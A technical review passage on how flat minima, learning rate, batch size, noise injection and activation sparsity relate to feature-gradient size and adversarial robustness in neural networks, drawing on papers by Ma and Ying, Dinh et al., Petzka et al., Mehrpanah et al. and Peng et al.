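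A model is feature robust for a matrix A with ‖A‖ ≤ 1 and constants δ and ε if replacing each feature vector φ with φ + αAφ changes the average loss by at most ε for every α between 0 and δ. Each feature vector moves by at most δ times its length, so δ = 0.1 allows shifts of up to 10%. Because the definition uses the average loss over the sample, a model can satisfy it even if its loss rises sharply on a few examples.

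Petzka and colleagues define relative flatness as

κ = Σ_{s,s′} ⟨w_s, w_s′⟩ tr(H_{s,s′}).

Here w_s is the row of weights belonging to neuron s, ⟨w_s, w_s′⟩ is the inner product of two rows, and H_{s,s′} contains the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to those rows. If the layer has a single neuron, κ is ‖w‖²tr(H). They prove that, at a local minimum, a random orthogonal matrix A (a rotation or reflection), scaled by δ, raises the loss by about δ²κ/(2m) on average, where m is the number of entries in the feature. The theorem assumes smooth functions and labels that stay the same under these changes. The assumption about labels is mild for attacks, since an adversarial perturbation by definition leaves the true label unchanged.

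The average rise in the loss over random matrices can be far below the worst case. In the logistic example, p = 0.99 requires a score of about 4.6. If w points along x, then ‖w‖ is also 4.6 and κ is about 21.1 × 0.0099 = 0.21. With 100 entries and δ = 0.1, the average rise is about 0.00001. A shift of the same length directly against w lowers the score by 0.46 and raises the loss by about 0.0058, more than 500 times the average rise.

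Relative flatness does limit the gradient, though. If the layer does not share its weights across positions, working out the second derivatives gives κ = E[‖φ‖² tr(∇²_φL)], where ∇²_φL is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the feature. If the layers above are linear or ReLU layers and the loss is cross-entropy, the argument about the Fisher trace applies to features just as it does to weights. It gives tr(∇²_φL) ≥ p‖∂L/∂φ‖² on each example, and therefore

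E[p ‖φ‖² ‖∂L/∂φ‖²] ≤ κ.

So when p is close to 1, κ is an upper bound on the product of the squared gradient and the squared length of the feature. Rescaling whole layers doesn't change this product, nor does it change the gradient norm scaled by the features' variance. Guarantees against the worst perturbation, such as those Walter and colleagues derive from relative flatness, need further assumptions.

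### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) object in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that the usual measures of flatness can change while the function a network computes stays the same. They were criticising claims about accuracy on new data, but the objection also matters for gradients. In their main example, they take two neighbouring ReLU layers, multiply the first layer's weights by α and divide the next layer's by α. The second derivatives of the loss with respect to the first layer's weights then shrink by a factor of α², and those for the next layer grow by the same factor. Dinh and colleagues also prove that every minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent minimum whose Hessian has an arbitrarily large trace.

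Models that compute the same function can differ in flatness. Let the output be f(x) = abx, with weights a and b, and let the only training example have x = 1 and y = 1, with loss ½(f − y)². Any a and b with ab = 1 fit the example exactly and give the same function, f(x) = x, with an input gradient of 1. The trace of the loss Hessian is a² + b², which is 2 when a = b = 1 but 100.01 when a = 10 and b = 0.1.

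One reply is that rescaling two layers can make a flat minimum sharp but cannot make a sharp one arbitrarily flat, as *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020) argues. In the example, a² + b² never falls below 2. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) proves lower bounds on the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian in networks without activation functions, including a bound that grows linearly with depth. In the same networks, a weight matrix with a small enough norm makes this eigenvalue arbitrarily large, as in the example.

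Normalisation weakens this reply. Dinh and colleagues consider weight normalisation, which represents a weight vector as a direction multiplied by a separate scale. Lengthening the vector that sets the direction changes no prediction, but it can make the loss arbitrarily flat with respect to that vector. A low raw trace may then reflect little more than long weight vectors. Dinh and colleagues expect batch normalisation to behave similarly. In that case, Ma and Ying's inequality compensates for the lengthening if one uses only the first layer's share of the trace, because ‖W₁‖² grows as fast as this share shrinks.

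Another reply is that training avoids lopsided solutions. Ma and Ying argue that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) nearly preserves the balance between neighbouring ReLU layers, and preserves it exactly only in the limit of tiny steps. In their fully connected network, the average norm of W₁ rose from 1.03 to 2.26 over the first 20,000 steps, but had reached only 2.27 by step 50,000. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) reports that deliberately rescaling a network trained on MNIST makes its sharpness jump, but that the sharpness then falls quickly as training continues. These results support comparing the traces of networks with the same architecture and similar training, but they do not make a single trace value, such as 50, meaningful by itself.

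The objection does not apply to relative flatness, because when a layer is rescaled, the change in the inner products of the weights cancels the change in the Hessian. In the two-weight network, κ is a²b² = 1 for either layer, whatever the scaling. Rescaling individual neurons can still change κ at the layer that receives their outputs. Petzka and colleagues remove this dependence by first rescaling each feature entry according to its variance over the data.

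Dinh and colleagues make the related point that the size of the input gradient depends on how the data is represented. Storing pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, and adjusting the first layer to match, makes the input gradient 255 times smaller. The pictures and predictions stay the same, so the permitted size of an attack has to be measured on the same pixel scale as the gradient.

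### Why the converse fails

These bounds show that a flat minimum implies small gradients, but the converse does not hold. In the two-weight network with a = 10 and b = 0.1, the hidden feature is ax = 10, and the gradient of the output with respect to it is b = 0.1. The squared gradient is therefore 0.01, while the trace is 100.01. Features with large norms have the same effect in larger networks, because the gradient for a weight matrix is the product of the gradient at the layer's output and the feature at its input. The loss may also be sharp in weights largely unrelated to the layer where the gradient is measured.

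When a bound's conditions hold, a large feature-gradient norm on the training data rules out a small trace, or, in Ma and Ying's version, a small trace relative to the factor ‖W‖²/‖x^l‖². This result does not automatically extend to held-out data, because the Hessian describes only the training loss. Ma and Ying extend their bound to inputs close to a training example if the weight gradient does not grow much when the weights change slightly.

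For an existing network, measuring the feature gradient directly is better than inferring it from the trace. The bounds are more useful for predicting the effect of training. If training lowers the trace while the other factors stay fixed, it lowers an upper bound on the feature gradients, but gradients well below that bound can still rise.

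## Whether ordinary training makes these gradients small

Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023) found in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* that the class scores of image classifiers have input gradients close to zero at the start of training, because the initial weights are small, and that these gradients grow as the network fits its data. The claim that ordinary training makes gradients small can therefore only mean that, among the many networks that fit the data equally well, training tends to reach ones with comparatively small gradients. The main argument for this is that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) cannot stay at a minimum that is too sharp for its step size.

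### The minima where SGD can stay

Gradient descent on the full training set can settle at a minimum only if the curvature there is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The limit is stricter for SGD because the curvature differs from batch to batch. Ma and Ying analyse this limit for a network with one output, a squared loss and weights that fit every training target exactly. Let a_i be the gradient of the output on example i with respect to the weights. Near such a minimum, example i contributes the curvature a_i a_iᵀ, so a step on a batch of B examples multiplies the weights' deviation from the minimum by the matrix I − (η/B) Σ a_i a_iᵀ, where the sum runs over the batch. The minimum is linearly stable if repeated multiplication by these random matrices does not make the deviation grow on average.

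Suppose a model has one weight and 100 training examples, and only one example has a nonzero gradient a, with a² = s. The average curvature is s/100, so full-batch gradient descent with learning rate η is stable up to s = 200/η. With one example per step, 99 steps in 100 leave the weight unchanged, and the other multiplies its deviation from the minimum by 1 − ηs. The deviation stays bounded only if s is at most 2/η, a limit 100 times stricter.

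For many weights, Ma and Ying quote a condition from earlier work by Wu, Ma and E. The average squared deviation stays bounded if

λ_max{(I − ηH)² + η² (n − B)/(B(n − 1)) Σ} ≤ 1.

Here λ_max is the largest eigenvalue, n is the number of training examples, H is the Hessian, and Σ is the average of (a_i a_iᵀ)² minus H², which measures how much the curvature varies between examples. The first term describes full-batch descent, and the second describes the effect of sampling, which is largest at batch size B = 1 and zero when the batch is the whole training set.

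Sampling also limits the trace of H. Suppose every a_i has the same squared length r, so that tr(H) = r. A step on one example changes the squared length of the deviation W by −η(2 − ηr)(a_i·W)², which is an increase if r is above 2/η. Averaging over B independently chosen examples weakens the sampling effect by a factor of B, so the trace can reach at most 2B/η. At η = 0.1, this limit is 20 for single examples and 400 for batches of 20. Full-batch descent directly limits only the largest eigenvalue, so a network with moderate curvature in thousands of directions can still have a very large trace.

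### Ma and Ying's bounds

Ma and Ying extend the analysis from the squared deviation to its k-th moment. They prove that if a minimum is stable at order k, then for every weight j

average over i of a_ij^{2k} ≤ 2^k B^{k−1}/η^k.

At k = 1, this limits the mean squared gradient for each weight to 2/η. Summing over w weights gives tr(H) ≤ 2w/η, which is 20 million for a network with a million weights at η = 0.1. Higher orders are more useful because the largest gradients dominate the average. As k grows, the bound approaches a_ij² ≤ 2B/η for every example and every weight. The assumption also becomes stronger, and in the limit it requires that no possible batch, used on its own, makes the deviation grow.

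Their inequality between weight gradients and input gradients turns these limits into a robustness bound. For any input x within a distance δ of a training example x_i,

|f(x) − f(x_i)| ≤ C√d (‖W₁ᵀ‖/min‖x_i‖) ((2nw/B)^{1/2k} √(2B/η) + 1) δ,

where d is the number of inputs and the two norms are of order 2k. The constant C comes from a smoothness assumption: when the weights move slightly, the length of the weight gradient must not exceed C times its original value plus one. The distance δ must also be small enough for a change of W₁ within that range to reproduce the change of input.

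The bound decreases with larger steps and smaller batches, but it is too loose to certify a classifier. A 28 × 28 pixel image has d = 784, so √d is 28. With B = 20 and η = 0.1, the last bracket is at least 21 even at very high order. If C and the ratio of norms are both 1, the bound still allows a shift of length 0.01 to change the output by 5.9, far more than the difference between typical targets of 0 and 1.

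The robustness bound holds for any data distribution, but only near training examples. To bound the error on new data, Ma and Ying also assume that most new examples lie within δ of a training example, that the network's outputs and the true function are bounded, and that the true function has a bounded gradient. The average squared error is then at most of order n^{1/k}δ² + εM², where ε is the share of new examples that lie more than δ from every training example and M bounds both the network's outputs and the true function.

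This works best for data near a low-dimensional surface. With 100 times as many examples, the gaps between them become about ten times smaller on a two-dimensional surface, but shrink by only about a fifth in 20 dimensions. Ma and Ying consider low-dimensional structure common in practice. However, a deliberate perturbation can move a picture off the surface where natural pictures lie, and the error bound does not cover such inputs.

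### Learning rate, batch size and width

Ma and Ying tested the predicted trends on small subsets of standard image datasets. They trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 500 neurons on 5,000 clothing pictures from five classes of FashionMNIST, and VGG-11 on 2,000 pictures from two classes of CIFAR-10. They varied the learning rate with the batch size fixed at 20, and the batch size with the learning rate fixed at 0.1, running each setting five times for 100,000 steps. The weight gradients and input gradients rose and fell together, and both tended to be small after training with a large learning rate or a small batch. A residual network trained on ten classes of CIFAR-100 showed a similar pattern.

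*Why neural networks find simple solutions* proposes a mechanism that works even when training stays well below the stability limit. A gradient step of size η on the batch loss L_B is close to following a continuous descent on a modified loss, L_B + (η/4)‖∇L_B‖². For example, if ηλ = 0.2 in a valley of curvature λ, one step multiplies the deviation by 0.8. Continuous descent over the same time would multiply it by 0.819 on the original loss and by 0.803 on the modified one. At a minimum, the gradients of different examples cancel on average, so the squared gradient of a random batch averages E‖∇L‖²/B. The extra term is then about

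(η/4B) E‖∇L‖²,

a penalty on the same squared weight gradient that limits the feature gradients. Doubling the learning rate or halving the batch doubles its strength. The coefficient is small, about 0.0002 at η = 0.1 and B = 128, so it mostly matters when many solutions fit the data almost equally well.

The experiments in the same paper trained ResNet-18, a residual network, on CIFAR-10 using SGD without momentum or data augmentation. Every network reached zero training loss. Higher learning rates and smaller batches consistently produced smaller gradients of the class scores with respect to the input and higher test accuracy. Repeating most of the experiments with momentum and with Adam gave very similar results. Weight decay also reduced the gradients, as did penalties on each weight matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

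Network width also affects the size of the gradients. Gamba and colleagues trained convolutional networks and ResNet-18 at many widths, with a fixed learning rate and with up to 20% of the training labels randomly changed. The Hessian trace and the gradient of the loss at the input both rose with width until the network was just wide enough to fit the whole training set, and then fell. In networks near this threshold, the score gradients kept growing through long training, whereas in much wider networks they almost levelled off once the network had fitted the data. The pattern across widths was the same on test images and on random noise. A learning rate that gives small gradients in a wide network may therefore give much larger ones in a network that can barely fit its data.

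Gamba and colleagues also prove a bound that shows how to make such comparisons fair. For a squared loss near a minimum, and up to smaller terms,

E‖∇ₓL‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖²/min‖x‖²) · 2L_max tr(H),

where L_max is the largest loss on any training example. If ‖W₁‖ is 2, the shortest input has length 10 and the trace is 50, the bound is 4L_max. It falls from 0.4 to 0.004 when L_max falls from 0.1 to 0.001, even if the minimum does not become any flatter. To isolate the effect of the learning rate on loss gradients, one should compare networks at the same training loss.

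### Larger learning rates make explanations more stable

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) applies these ideas to attribution maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. A common map is the gradient of the predicted class's log-probability with respect to the input image. An attacker can greatly change this map with a perturbation that barely alters the prediction. How fast the map changes depends on the curvature of the log-probability with respect to the input.

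Their Proposition 1 states that, of two networks trained by SGD at constant learning rates, the one with the larger rate has the lower expected input curvature, at least approximately. It assumes that training is near convergence at a linearly stable minimum and that the loss is smooth. The argument combines a ceiling of 2/η on the trace with the inequality from *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, which divides the squared weight gradient by

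c(x) = Σ_l ‖x^{l−1}‖² / (‖W_l‖² ‖∂x^{l−1}/∂x⁰‖²).

Here x^{l−1} is the feature entering layer l and W_l is that layer's weight matrix. Assumption (iii) is that c(x) does not fall as the learning rate rises. This assumes a lot, because c(x) includes the early layers' sensitivity to the input, which is part of what the proposition is meant to control. Mehrpanah and colleagues support the assumption with measurements on a three-layer network trained on MNIST, where c(x) rose with the learning rate, most clearly late in training.

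Even with assumption (iii), the conclusion does not strictly follow, because a lower ceiling does not guarantee a lower value. Suppose c(x) is 1 in both networks. The ceiling on input curvature is 20 at η = 0.1 and 10 at η = 0.2. If the actual curvatures are 5 and 6, both are below their ceilings, but the network trained with the larger learning rate has the higher curvature. The ceiling of 2/η also needs adjusting for batch size, since larger batches can raise the limit on the trace to as much as 2B/η. The proposition is therefore best read as a prediction, with most of the evidence coming from the experiments.

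They trained ResNet-50 and the vision Transformer ViT-B/16 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and stopped training at a set training loss for a fair comparison. They raised ResNet-50's learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5. The Transformer became unstable at a single high rate, so they raised its rate from 0.001 to 0.1 in the main body and to 0.01 in the final classifier. They then searched for a perturbation that turned the attribution map as far as possible from its original direction while roughly preserving the output. The sensitivity score is the distance between the original and perturbed maps after scaling each to length 1, minus a very small penalty for changes in the output, so it runs from about 0 to 2.

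| Training method | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |

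SAM trains on the loss at weights perturbed in the locally worst direction. On ResNet-50, the high learning rate did about as well as the explicit penalty, and the penalty made training roughly four times slower. But the low rate is a weak baseline because it gave noticeably lower accuracy. Mehrpanah and colleagues chose it so that all the other methods would train without diverging. The gain over a well-tuned learning rate would probably be smaller than the sixfold drop in the table. The gain also depended on the data. For a small vision Transformer on STL-10, which has few labelled images, the score fell only from 0.69 to 0.65.

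These figures measure the robustness of explanations, not how often an attack changes the prediction. The score ignores the length of the gradient, which determines how fast the loss rises. In a two-class linear classifier, the gradient of the log-probability points along the same line everywhere, so the map keeps its direction as long as the predicted class stays the same. The sensitivity is then zero however steep the classifier is, but a tiny perturbation may still change its prediction. The experiment supports the idea that large learning rates produce smoother functions, but showing that predictions are robust would require testing attacks on the predictions themselves.

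The gain often does not extend to attention maps, another kind of explanation for Transformers. Softmax attention gives each image patch a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. An attack can't change the map much if the weights must stay almost uniform, but if they can concentrate on one patch, it may be able to move nearly all the weight to another, changing the map by a Euclidean distance of about 1.41. Proposition 2 states this in terms of entropy, which is high when attention is spread out. The lower the minimum entropy a layer can reach, the further an attack might move its map. Larger learning rates tend to enlarge the weight matrices that compute attention, which lowers this minimum.

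On Imagenette with softmax attention, the high learning rate raised the sensitivity of the attention map averaged over layers from 0.03 to 0.11, and of the map combining layers in sequence from 0.12 to 0.35. The final layer's map stayed at 0.14. When softmax was replaced with a form of attention whose weights need not add up to 1, the high learning rate helped several maps, and the sensitivity of the sequential map fell from 0.29 to 0.17. This worked only with the GELU activation function. On CIFAR-10, however, the final layer's map became almost completely stable even with softmax.

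### Noise in the hidden features

A more direct way to make the loss insensitive to hidden features is to add noise to them during training. Adding independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each entry of x^l changes the average loss by about ½σ² tr(∇²L), where ∇²L contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to x^l. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, derive the effect of noise in all layers at once. Apart from a remainder containing higher derivatives, it adds the penalty

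½ Σ_l σ_l² E[tr(J_lᵀ H_out J_l)],

where J_l contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to x^l, and H_out contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. For a squared loss, the trace is simply the sum of the squared entries of J_l. For cross-entropy, H_out depends only on the predicted probabilities, and the penalty is never negative.

This penalty limits the feature gradient directly. By the same argument as for the Fisher trace, tr(J_lᵀ H_out J_l) is at least p‖∂L/∂x^l‖² on each example, where p is the probability of the correct label. Suppose the noise variance at one layer is 0.1, the layer's penalty averages 0.02, and p is at least 0.9 on every example. The trace then averages 0.4, so the feature gradient's mean squared length is at most about 0.44 and its root-mean-square length at most about 0.67. Independent noise, unlike a flat minimum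 in a network with shared weights, covers every direction in which the feature can move.

Camuto and colleagues compared the penalty with the remainder in six-layer networks with 256 neurons per layer. At initialisation, the penalty was larger for every batch and noise level they tried, and it stayed larger over the first 100 training steps. They also trained networks on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with the penalty in place of the noise. The test loss followed nearly the same course as with noise of variance 0.1, and so did the trace of the Hessian in a smaller network.

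The result also makes Peng and colleagues' intuition about shifting features more precise. Updates to the early weights act somewhat like noise in the features that later layers receive. If these shifts average zero and have covariance matrix S, their effect on the loss is about ½ tr(S∇²L). This term penalises curvature only in directions where the features shift, and it fades as the updates become smaller. Injected noise avoids both problems, but if the noise has a fixed size, a network can reduce its effect by enlarging its features. Camuto and colleagues also treat noise proportional to each feature entry, which the network can't reduce in this way.

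### Choosing training settings

The first settings to change are the learning rate η and the batch size B. If the stability ceiling keeps the gradients small, raising η tenfold lowers the ceiling on the squared gradient tenfold and on its length by a factor of about 3.2. The actual drop at hidden layers could be larger or smaller, because the learning-rate experiments measured input gradients or the stability of explanations, not hidden-layer gradients. When a larger batch is needed for speed, raising η in proportion keeps η/B unchanged, and therefore the implicit penalty too. If η stays fixed, going from 128 to 1,024 examples per batch makes the penalty eight times weaker.

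To measure the effect of learning rate on a particular network, one can train it at several rates, each about three times the last, until training becomes unstable. The runs should stop at the same training loss and be repeated with several random seeds. They should be compared by the feature-gradient norm on held-out data, scaled by the spread of the features. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that average sensitivity in ResNet-50 rose again when the learning rate became too high. If changing the learning rate is not enough, adding noise to the hidden layers gives more direct control, since the noise variance sets the strength of the penalty at each layer.

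The stability argument does not apply early in training, when the weights are not yet near a minimum. Larger learning rates may still reduce sensitivity before then, as they did in the MNIST network well before convergence. The argument also weakens if the learning rate η is very small by the end of training, because the ceiling of 2B/η rises as η falls. The network may keep the flatness it acquired earlier, but stability no longer requires it.

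Adaptive optimisers change the limit on curvature. Adam divides each weight's step by v, the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so if we ignore momentum, the limit for a single weight is about 2v/η. At η = 0.001, this is 20 for a weight with v = 0.01 and 2,000 for a weight with v = 1, so training with Adam can stay stable at higher curvature for weights with larger gradients. Mehrpanah and colleagues exclude adaptive optimisers from their argument because the noise has a different structure. *Why neural networks find simple solutions* reports similar results with Adam, which suggests that the trend can persist, but 2/η can no longer be used to estimate its size.

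With cross-entropy loss, a network can also get below the ceiling by becoming confident. In logistic regression with one example whose input has norm 10, the trace is 100p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct label. The trace is 25 at p = 0.5, above the ceiling of 20 for η = 0.1 and single-example batches, but about 1 at p = 0.99. A network that fits its data with high confidence can therefore be stable at a large learning rate even if its class scores change steeply with the features.

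## Activation sparsity as indirect evidence

Activation sparsity is common in trained networks, and Peng and colleagues set out to explain it through implicit adversarial robustness. Li and co-authors documented it in 2022 across several architectures and tasks. In the language model T5, skipping inactive neurons could ideally eliminate about 90% of the computation in the second layers of the MLP blocks. Each neuron is active for some input, and the training objective contains no penalty that encourages sparsity. If Peng and colleagues are right, a large share of inactive neurons in a forward pass might be a sign that training has kept the feature gradients small.

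### Three ways to shrink a feature gradient

At the input of an MLP block, the squared length of the feature gradient is ηᵀKKᵀη, where K is the block's first weight matrix and η is again the gradient at the pre-activations, not the learning rate. Each entry of η is g_i, the gradient at one neuron's output, times the slope of that neuron's activation function. The feature gradient can be small because most neurons have a slope of zero, because the weights in K are small, or because η points in directions that Kᵀ maps close to zero.

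When most slopes are zero, the block has gradient sparsity. A ReLU neuron has slope 1 when active and 0 when off, so gradient sparsity and activation sparsity are the same in ReLU networks. Peng and colleagues try to rule out the other two routes, which would leave sparsity as the only way for training to reduce the feature gradient.

They cite Merrill and co-authors as evidence against shrinking weights, since that group found in 2021 that the parameter norms of Transformers grow during training, even with weight decay. To argue against badly transmitted directions, they say that the non-zero eigenvalues of KKᵀ, which are the squared singular values of K, are of similar size. If so, K transmits all directions about equally well, except those it does not transmit at all. For a large matrix with random initial weights, 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons, random matrix theory predicts that the largest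 non-zero eigenvalue is about ((1 + ½)/(1 − ½))² = 9 times the smallest, so the singular values differ by a factor of about 3 at most. For later training, they prove separate bounds for the accumulated features and the accumulated gradients, but not for their product, which makes up K, so they rely on measurements there.

This argument has a gap, because 2,304 of the 3,072 eigenvalues are zero. If 99% of the squared length of η lies in the directions with zero eigenvalues, the feature gradient's squared length is about 100 times smaller than it would be otherwise, even though just as many neurons are active. Peng and colleagues reply that if η lay entirely in those directions, no gradient would reach the earlier layers, and that this rarely happens. This rules out only the extreme case, and a residual connection would still carry gradient to the earlier layers. They leave residual connections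 to future work and suggest using blocks with more inputs than neurons, which would have no zero eigenvalues at initialisation.

### Theorem 3

Theorem 3 connects flatness to sparsity without any of these arguments. It covers networks whose features are single vectors, with layer normalisation before every MLP block and no trainable scaling factors. Extending it to Transformers requires separate weight noise for each token. As in Ma and Ying's argument, the squared gradient for K on one example is ‖η‖²‖x‖², and layer normalisation fixes ‖x‖² at d, the number of entries in x. The block's second matrix contributes ‖g_V‖²‖α‖², where g_V is the gradient at the block's output and α holds the neurons' outputs. Adding up the blocks, and using the same approximation for the trace as Theorem 2, gives

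tr(H) ≳ d Σ_l E‖η^l‖² + Σ_l E[‖g_V^l‖² ‖α^l‖²].

In a ReLU network, E‖η‖² equals the average number of active neurons times the mean of g_i² over the active ones. Suppose one block's share of the trace is 6, d is 768, and the mean of g_i² over active neurons is 0.0001. Then at most 6/(768 × 0.0001) ≈ 78 of the 3,072 neurons (2.5%) can be active on average. If training flattens the minimum without shrinking the gradients at the active neurons, this limit falls.

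As in Theorem 2, the feature gradient appears only if the network has the added zeroth biases. In an ordinary network, flatness can therefore produce sparsity directly, but bounding the feature gradient also requires the factor ‖K‖², since ‖Kᵀη‖² ≤ ‖K‖²‖η‖². Growing weights help rule out the alternatives to sparsity, but they also increase this factor. If the number of active neurons halves while every weight in K doubles and the gradients g stay the same, the squared feature gradient can double.

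### Activation functions with a shifted plateau

With ReLU, one cannot tell whether training favours small outputs or zero slopes. To separate the two, Peng and colleagues designed an activation function that is flat over an interval of width 3 and has a slope of at least 1 everywhere else. They made four versions by shifting it 1.6 left or right and 1.6 up or down. In one version, a neuron has zero slope and outputs 1.6 when its pre-activation is between 0.1 and 3.1. If training favoured small outputs, pre-activations would tend to fall outside this interval.

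They trained ViT-Base, a vision Transformer, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with each version. In most layers, at least 70% of the neurons ended up on the plateau, regardless of its position. These neurons output 1.6 or −1.6, so activation sparsity disappeared, but gradient sparsity remained. This is good evidence against the idea that training generally pushes activations or pre-activations towards zero.

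The experiment is an imperfect model of ordinary training. All four networks had zeroth biases, which Peng and colleagues say in their 2026 reworking they included to strengthen the effect. The plateau was also about as wide as the range of most pre-activations in ordinary networks, so many neurons could reach it with only small changes in their pre-activations.

### Making networks sparser

Peng and colleagues also used the theory to increase sparsity, through two main modifications. They added zeroth biases before every MLP block and replaced ReLU with J-SquaredReLU, which is zero for negative x and ½((x + 1)² − 1) otherwise. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero and then keeps rising, so lowering a positive pre-activation reduces the slope even before the neuron switches off. They also kept the scaling factors of layer normalisation at 1 or above, because Theorem 3 predicts more sparsity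 when the block's inputs have large norms.

They trained ViT-Base/16 on ImageNet-1K photographs for 300 epochs and T5-Base on C4, a large collection of web text, for 100,000 steps. The 2026 paper by Peng and colleagues adds three more image models. The table gives each model's share of active neurons on test data. Each model was trained once.

| Model and data | Active, ordinary | Active, modified | Test result, ordinary | Test result, modified |
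|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base/16, ImageNet-1K | 8.7% | 5.5% | 77.35% accuracy | 76.77% accuracy |
| Swin Transformer-Base, ImageNet-1K | 5.7% | 4.1% | 79.75% accuracy | 79.82% accuracy |
| ViT-Large, Places365 | 3.9% | 1.8% | 54.81% accuracy | 54.60% accuracy |
| ViT-Base, part of LAION-400M | 9.2% | 7.5% | loss 0.984 | loss 1.067 |
| T5-Base, C4 | 29.9% | 18.0% | loss 4.88 | loss 4.78 |

On training batches, averaged over all of training, the share fell from 10.4% to 4.6% in ViT-Base/16 on ImageNet-1K and from 30.2% to 15.3% in T5. For the ViT, the relative improvement was only about 20% in preliminary runs without the limit on the scaling factors, as one would expect if longer inputs favour sparsity.

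Adding the modifications to already trained networks worked less consistently. In T5, 19.9% of neurons were active after fine-tuning with the modifications, compared with 30.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, at almost the same loss. In the ViT, the share of active neurons rose from 8.7% to 10.2%, still below the 12.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, but accuracy dropped to 74.46%.

These results support the theory better than the mere existence of sparsity does, because the changes followed from the theory and had the predicted effect. But the experiments tested only the link between flatness and sparsity. None of them attacked a network through its image or text inputs or its hidden features, so they did not measure robust accuracy for the sparser models or the ordinary ones.

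### Checks of the assumptions

Peng and colleagues also checked whether training was shrinking the gradient in the other ways. In the ViT, the sum of the squared weights in K rose quickly and then declined slowly, and the gradients g at the neurons' outputs grew. Most of the sparsity appeared early, while both were growing. But in T5, g fell rapidly before levelling off. Smaller gradients at the neurons' outputs can make a minimum flatter without switching any neurons off, so the case that only sparsity flattens the minimum is weaker for T5.

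A network could also keep η small by having active neurons only where g is small, but in most layers of both models, the measured gradients at active neurons were about as large as those at all neurons, or larger.

The eigenvalues of KKᵀ were less uniform than at initialisation. In the modified ViT, the non-zero eigenvalues varied within a layer by a factor of up to 300, though mostly by less than 100. In its deep layers, the central 70% or so lay within a factor of 80, falling to about 40 by the end. The corresponding singular values of K lay within a factor of about 9, falling to about 6. T5's decoder, which produces text, was similar, but the eigenvalues in its encoder, which reads the input, were more spread out.

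The relative size of the two terms in Theorem 3 also varied. In the modified ViT, the coefficient of ‖η‖² was at least 622. The coefficient of ‖α‖², which favours small outputs directly, was close to 1 in deep layers but could exceed 625 in shallow layers late in training. Sparsity in those layers may therefore result more from pressure on the outputs than on the gradients.

### Gradients can grow while neurons switch off

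In the 2026 paper, Peng and colleagues replace the inequality with an exact equation. For a ReLU block with single-vector features,

average number of active neurons = E[‖x‖²‖η‖²] / E[‖x‖² g_i² | neuron i active].

The numerator, called the "augmented flatness" of K, equals the mean squared gradient of the loss with respect to K, so the equation does not assume that the network fits its data well. The equation also holds for an untrained network, so it cannot explain sparsity unless we know how the two quantities change. The version used for Transformers treats each token as if it had its own copy of the weights, which avoids cancellation.

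They measured both quantities throughout training of ViT-Base/16 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K. The numerator rose, especially at the beginning, but the denominator rose faster, so the number of active neurons fell. They state that they have no theoretical explanation for this.

A rising numerator counts against reading sparsity as a sign of shrinking gradients. It means that η grew on average unless the block's inputs became longer, and Peng and colleagues suspect that the inputs became shorter on ImageNet. Sparsity may have kept the gradients smaller than they would otherwise have been, but they were probably not smaller than at the start of training. This fits Gamba and colleagues' observation that input gradients start near zero and grow as a network fits its data.

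### Other explanations of sparsity

Several other accounts predict sparsity without requiring small feature gradients. Li and co-authors calculated the first training step for the last MLP block and found that the gradient has a component that lowers the activations. This calculation assumes that the weights are independent of the data, which is true only at the start of training. In 2023, Andriushchenko and co-authors found a similar component in two-layer networks trained with SAM, and in a separate paper proved that stochastic gradient descent produces sparsity in a simplified two-layer network. Also in 2023, Bricken and co-authors obtained sparser networks by adding noise to the training examples.

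Peng and colleagues object that these explanations cover only shallow networks, the first step or special training methods. The objection is fair, and the plateau experiment counts against any explanation in which activations always move towards zero. But several causes can act together, and in an ordinary ReLU network they all produce sparsity. Suppose 95% of networks with small feature gradients are sparse, and so are 80% of networks with large ones. Finding that a network is sparse then multiplies the odds that its gradients are small by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. Since almost every trained Transformer is sparse, the real factor may be no larger.

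A sparse block can also have a large gradient. If only one neuron is active, with g = 1 and a row of K of length 10, the feature gradient has length 10. If 100 neurons are active, each with g = 0.1 and a row of length 1, and the rows are perpendicular, the gradient has length 1. A neuron that is off adds nothing to the gradient, but a small shift in the feature can switch it on. If its pre-activation is −0.01 and its row has length 1, a shift of just over 0.01 can be enough.

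### Sparse and compressible networks under attack

Peng and colleagues name *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) as their main inspiration. Puigcerver and colleagues studied networks that are sparse by design, in which a router sends each input to only one or a few of several sub-networks, called experts. They asked whether sparsity leads to robustness, whereas Peng and colleagues argue from robustness to sparsity. Treating sparsity as a sign of robustness requires the kind of evidence that Puigcerver and colleagues looked for.

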